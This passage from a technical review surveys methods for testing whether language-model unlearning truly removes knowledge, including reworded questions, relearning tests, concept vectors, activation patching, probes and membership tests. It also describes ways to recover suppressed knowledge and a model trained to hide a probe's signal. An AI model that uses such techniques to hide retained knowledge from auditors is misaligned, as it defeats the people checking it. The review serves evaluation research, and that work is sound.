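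About a third of the facts also appeared in the texts that the model was supposed to keep. Of the 2,922 book facts that MUSE's questions covered, 84% did. A model that answers those questions correctly may therefore be using knowledge it was supposed to keep.

LUCID dropped the shared facts and wrote roughly four questions for each remaining fact. The table shows how many answers about the books contained the whole correct answer.

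| Model | MUSE (100 questions) | LUCID (111,855 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 25 | 4,729 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for departing from the original model | 6 | 3,490 |
| NPO, with training on retained text | 0 | 1,435 |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that LUCID finds far more cases than MUSE, but that is mostly because it has a thousand times as many questions. The share of remembered answers that each unlearning method removes is more informative. On MUSE's questions, gradient ascent seems to have removed three quarters of them and NPO all of them. On LUCID's, gradient ascent removed only about a quarter and NPO about 70%.

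LUCID's questions are far from perfect. When people checked a sample, only 61% of the facts extracted from the books were accurate, and 84% of the answers agreed with the text. The results also depend on the step that drops shared facts. In the news data, leaving it out raised the share of answers that counted as remembered after gradient ascent from 5.3% to 10.5%.

Even a complete list of questions about a fact can miss that the model could still deduce it from other facts. For example, a model that no longer states who someone's grandfather was can work it out if it still knows who the person's father was and who the father's father was. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with 55 facts, including family relationships. Making one of these facts impossible to deduce can require removing more than ten others. None of the four unlearning methods tested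 removed 80% of the facts it needed to remove while keeping 80% of the rest.

### Asking in other ways

In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an auditing framework that asks a model the same questions in several ways, some designed to get answers from a model that tends to refuse. They applied it to six unlearning methods on two benchmarks, and to the released Harry Potter model.

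On ordinary questions, the Harry Potter model's answers contained a little over half of the correct wording, while the original model's contained nearly all of it. The most effective rewording of the questions recovered about half of the lost wording. The direction of a question also mattered. The model answered that Hogwarts had no headmaster, but when asked who Albus Dumbledore was, it answered that he was the headmaster of Hogwarts.

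Chen, Zhang and colleagues used only 35 questions, all selected because the original and unlearned models differed on them. Almost any change of wording might turn some of the unlearned model's failures into successes, so the size of the recovery is uncertain. The Dumbledore answer is harder to dismiss because the question did not mention Hogwarts or a headmaster.

Among the other methods, training a model to refuse seemed to work on ordinary questions but worked poorly when the questions were reworded. Methods that taught the model a plausible alternative answer were more robust to rewording. Gradient ascent sometimes reduced answers to a string of repeated letters, and rewording the question did not fix this.

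The results differed most between kinds of knowledge. Unlearning substantially lowered scores on questions about invented authors, who had been introduced in a short round of fine-tuning, and the special prompts made little difference. But many of the unlearned models still answered well about real people covered in the original training, even without special prompts. Some scored higher than the original model, so in those cases there was no suppression for the audit to detect.

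### Training on some facts and testing others

A relearning test must not teach the model the answers, so Deeb and Roger retrained the unlearned model on some of the removed facts and tested it on others. They used Llama 3 8B and three groups of multiple-choice questions: dates of twentieth-century events, general exam subjects, and a version of WMDP in which no questions shared information. In each group, they retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others.

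The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU. This rate is the unlearned model's accuracy as a share of the original model's after the same retraining. The result covers only models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on material they were meant to keep. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on that material fell to the level of guessing, accuracy on the removed dates was still high after retraining.

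Guessing adds to both models' accuracies, so a recovery rate of 88% doesn't mean that 88% of the knowledge survived. If the original model scored 70% on a four-choice test and the unlearned one scored 61.6%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would still have 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

Two checks support the design. First, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays and trained it on some of them. Its accuracy on the others reached at most 31.2%, not far above chance, so the training itself taught the model little about the facts in the test. Second, they built a model that was certain to contain hidden knowledge. They taught it birthdays in the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

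A high recovery rate is therefore strong evidence that the knowledge was still there. A low rate is weaker evidence that it was removed, because an unlearning method could have hidden each fact in a different place, in which case recovering some facts might not help recover the others. The test also needs facts that cannot be guessed from one another, so it does not work for a skill such as programming.

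When Deeb and Roger taught the model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them, the results differed from those for the real facts. With RMU, the recovery rate was again high. With the other two methods, it was below 35%, and guessing alone would account for most of that. This fits Chen, Zhang and colleagues' finding that knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning is easier to remove than knowledge from the original training. Many unlearning benchmarks use fine-tuned knowledge, so their results may be too optimistic about removing knowledge from the original training.

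### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used further training to distinguish two kinds of forgetting that look the same on ordinary scores. They call forgetting reversible if brief retraining brings a model's performance close to its level before unlearning, and irreversible if performance stays low.

The table gives one example, in which Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, received 100 unlearning requests in a row. It was trained on random words in place of the real ones. The two versions differed only in the size of the training steps, which were six times as large in the second. The scores show how accurately the model predicts text. Before unlearning, it scored 78.9% on the text to forget and 65.5% on the text to keep.

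| Training steps | Text to forget, after unlearning | Text to forget, after relearning | Text to keep, after unlearning | Text to keep, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.1% | 80.8% | 0.4% | 65.3% |
| Larger | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% |

Nobody could have predicted from the scores after unlearning which model would recover. But neither model is a good example of unlearning, because both also lost the text they were meant to keep. The first model's underlying ability to predict text was mostly intact, while the second model was broken. Xu, Liu and colleagues reserve the plain term "irreversible forgetting" for cases where only the target knowledge stays lost, and none of their results for Yi-6B clearly shows that.

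In the reversible cases, some of the relearning used the removed text itself, and accuracy on that text ended slightly above its original level, so the training probably taught the models some of it again rather than only recovering what remained. The study compared these models with the original but not with a model never trained on the text. It shows convincingly that a model can score near zero and still be nearly intact, but it gives much weaker evidence about whether particular facts remained.

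### Reading knowledge inside the model

Training changes the model under test. Measurements of its weights and internal activity avoid this, and some can indicate where the knowledge is.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* looked for "concept vectors", which are columns of weights that make a recognisable group of words more likely. Researchers find them by translating each column into the words it promotes, so one that promotes "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore" and "wizard" would be a concept vector for Harry Potter. The paper's benchmark covers hundreds of concepts. Unlearning left the vectors almost unchanged, but disabling them removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attempts to extract it.

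Disabling the vectors affects the model's answers, which makes them better evidence of knowledge than a trace that could be deleted without any effect. The method covers only concepts concentrated in a readable vector. A vector left unchanged by unlearning is evidence that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed, but a change in the vector would not rule out copies elsewhere in the model.

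An earlier study, *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), put parts of the original model back into the unlearned one to see which restored the knowledge. It found that unlearning had changed how strongly the last layers used the stored vectors but had not changed the vectors.

An image classifier may need to change very little to pass an ordinary unlearning test. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that many methods mainly disturb the match between a network's internal features and its final classification step. A simple new classifier trained on those features recovered nearly the original accuracy. They also showed that adjusting only the final step can reduce accuracy on the forgotten images to almost nothing while preserving accuracy on the rest. This is a clear case of suppression, though a language model has no comparable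 list of classes to relabel.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

The tests so far mostly give a separate answer for each model or concept. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) wanted a single score from 0 (knowledge fully intact) to 1 (knowledge erased as thoroughly as if the model had never seen it).

The method needs the original model, the unlearned model and a retrained reference. It runs the original model on a question from the removed material, but replaces its internal activity at one layer with another model's. The original's remaining layers then finish the calculation. If the replacement activity still carries the fact, those layers can use it, and the correct answer remains likely.

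They first take the activity from the retrained reference and measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls. They call this fall Δ₁. It shows how much the layer normally contributes to the fact, and layers where it is 0.05 or less are left out. They then take the activity from the unlearned model and measure the fall again, as Δ₂. For each layer:

erased share = Δ₂ / Δ₁, limited to between 0 and 1

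The Unlearning Depth Score is the average of these shares, with more weight for layers where Δ₁ is larger. In one example, the tested fact was that an invented author wrote historical fiction. At layer 13, the reference's activity lowered the log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's activity lowered it by 0.299, so the erased share was 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209, so most of the knowledge was still usable.

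The logit lens, a simpler method that translates a layer's activity directly into words, gave the same example an erasure score of 0.801. Unlearning had apparently changed the activity's form so that direct translation failed, but the original model's later layers could still decode it.

Lee, Kim and Jo tested the Unlearning Depth Score on models whose training history they knew. Models trained on all of the material to be removed scored 0.002, while those trained without 10%, 50% and 100% of it scored 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000, respectively. They also compared how well 20 measures separated 30 models trained on the material from 30 that were not. The Unlearning Depth Score had an AUC of 0.971, compared with 0.722 for a measure of how much of the correct wording appeared in a model's answers.

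The score also showed that unlearning can be uneven within one model. A model that had learned to answer "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on people's names and book titles.

The method's main weakness is that it cannot distinguish a model that lost only the target knowledge from one whose internal activity is useless for every purpose, because the erased share cannot exceed 1. It has been tested only on invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, mostly in a model with a billion weights. The method needs a reference to put its scores on a fixed scale, but Lee, Kim and Jo could still use Δ₂ without one to rank 150 unlearned models in almost the same order as with one.

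### Can an internal measurement predict recovery?

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared an internal measurement with what happened after further training. For each question about an invented author, they checked whether the author's name was among the ten words that the model's middle and later layers indicated most strongly, even though the model did not write it. They scaled the result so that 0 matched a retrained reference and 1 matched the original model.

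In 85% of 398 public models produced by eight unlearning methods, the names were more accessible than in the reference, and the median score was 0.69. Models with higher scores needed less training to recover the removed knowledge (rank correlation −0.70). The score was more weakly correlated with how much knowledge came back. That correlation was 0.35 overall and only 0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, for which an auditor would most want a reliable warning.

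The measurement was barely better than chance at predicting which individual facts would return, with an AUC of 0.504 in the version the researchers had fixed in advance. Song, Liu and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route that many facts share, so which facts return when it reopens depends on the new training.

They also used the measurement as a training target. As they penalised the internal traces more heavily, the score improved, falling from 0.67 to 0.55, but forgetting got worse, with the share of facts that returned after further training rising from 28% to 39%. A developer who trains against an audit therefore needs a different test to check the result.

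### Probes for memorised text

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal activity. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to distinguish text that a model had memorised, such as the opening of a common software licence, from unmemorised passages in the same style. They tested each probe on a passage left out of its training, so it could not succeed by recognising particular words.

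The probes worked in all three models tested and were hardly affected by unlearning. In a small model built for the purpose, five unlearning methods left the probe's accuracy at 100%, although the model stopped reciting the text.

A probe result means little unless it is compared with the result from the same network with random weights. Rupa and Andy measured the signal as the probe's accuracy on memorised text minus its accuracy at telling apart two sets of unmemorised text. This difference averaged 0.323 in one pretrained model and 0.188 in the same network with random weights, which had memorised nothing. More than half of the signal could therefore come from the texts and the network's design. Training clearly added something, though, because the strongest readings were at different layers in the two networks.

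Probes can also make information look removed when it isn't. When Rupa and Andy trained a model to hide the signal, the probe's accuracy sometimes fell below 50%. The information was still there, because reversing the answers of a probe that is wrong 90% of the time makes it right 90% of the time. A model that scored far below chance (25%) on WMDP would also still have the information.

### When a test finds memory that may not be there

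Most of the errors described so far make unlearning look better than it is, but a test can also make it look worse. After unlearning, a reasoning model sometimes omits the material it was meant to forget from its answer but still includes it in its written reasoning. Treating this difference as a measure of hidden memory can overstate how much the model still knows.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, tested this interpretation. They taught a distilled reasoning model about 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase (a canary), and then applied NPO to the answers only. When they gave the model the first six tokens of a canary, the complete phrase appeared in 60% of its answers and 83% of its reasoning texts.

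Then, without changing the weights, they replaced the model's reasoning with a short neutral sentence. The share of answers containing the phrase fell from 60% to 37%, also a drop of 23 points. With no reasoning, the share fell to 20%. If changing the text before the answer can shift the result as much as the supposed leak does, the gap does not reliably measure what the weights contain.

In another training run, the gap was 18 points, but replacing the reasoning raised the share of answers with the canary phrase to almost 100%. In a different model, unlearning had failed completely, and every answer still contained the canary. Yet the gap was −92 points, because the model often left out the marker that closes its reasoning, and the software then counted the whole output as the answer.

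These results don't show that the knowledge was gone. Li, Fan and Zhuang suggest that the model may have been repeating a pattern from its training on reasoning texts, which the unlearning did not affect. But the prompt supplied only the start of each phrase, so the rest must have come from the model's weights. The experiment casts more doubt on the gap as a measurement than on the claim that the knowledge survived.

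*Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) gives a cleaner example of a false alarm. It applies a common test to models retrained without the removed records, which should pass. The test compares how well a model predicts the removed records with how well it predicts records it never trained on. If unlearning worked, the two groups should look alike, with an AUC near 0.5. The AUC was about 0.47 on a collection of scientific abstracts, but on a collection of books it was 0.122 for one model and 0.257 for another. The test would therefore have rejected models that had never been fine-tuned on the removed records.

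The problem was the comparison group, because its books came from a different population and the test was partly detecting that difference. When Gulati and Wunder took comparison books from the same pool as the removed ones, the second model's AUC moved from 0.257 to 0.523.

Gulati and Wunder also found the reverse problem, in which models passed the membership test because they had lost the ability to predict almost anything. On the abstracts, four of the seven strengths of gradient ascent in one series had an average AUC near 0.5, but the models' perplexity on text they should have kept had risen by a factor of between 13 and 49 million. Gulati and Wunder therefore required each model to pass three tests, covering membership, targeted change and general ability. The retrained models passed all three, but none of the unlearned models did. The study used small models and only three training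 runs per setting, so it does not show that the methods can never pass.

### Where the tests agree and conflict

Most of the evidence indicates that common unlearning methods leave much of the knowledge from a model's original training in place. Tests using special prompts, further training and concept vectors all support this conclusion. These tests rely on different assumptions, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain all the results.

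The two internal scores for invented authors also agree fairly well. Across the models that Song, Liu and colleagues measured, a higher accessibility score went with a lower Unlearning Depth Score, with a rank correlation of −0.72. That still leaves room for disagreement about particular methods:

| Measurement | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score, one selected model per method (1 = erased) | 0.667 | 0.619 |
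| Accessibility score, median of many models (0 = like the reference) | 0.88 | 0.00 |

RMU is slightly ahead in the first row and NPO is far ahead in the second, partly because the rows describe different selections of models. Some versions of RMU had a depth score of 0.99 and recovered none of the tested facts after further training, while other versions recovered about 70%. The settings can matter as much as the method, so results from a single model are weak evidence about RMU in general.

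Studies disagree more sharply about general measures of internal change. Xu, Liu and colleagues distinguished reversible from irreversible collapse by measuring how similar two models' internal activity was and how sensitive their predictions were to each weight. Lee, Kim and Jo tried measures of the same two kinds and found them poor at separating models that had seen the removed material from models that had not, with AUCs of 0.648 and 0.712. Both findings can be right, because a collapsed model differs from its original almost everywhere, whereas a model that lacks a few facts may differ very little.

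Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, use weight sensitivity more cautiously, to see where unlearning changed a model. For one RMU model, sensitivity shifted by 7.1% on hazardous text, 6.0% on harmless text from the same fields and 0.2% on general text. The shift was concentrated in the right fields, but within them it was almost as large on harmless text as on hazardous text. Ataee and Triantafillou state that a large shift does not prove removal.

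Probes and retraining can disagree too. Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models have low accuracy even though prompts can still bring out the knowledge. A probe measures the activations that a particular text produces, and RMU disrupts those activations. Further training can still use whatever remains in the weights. When the two tests conflict, the successful recovery is the better evidence, as long as a model that never had the knowledge fails the same test.
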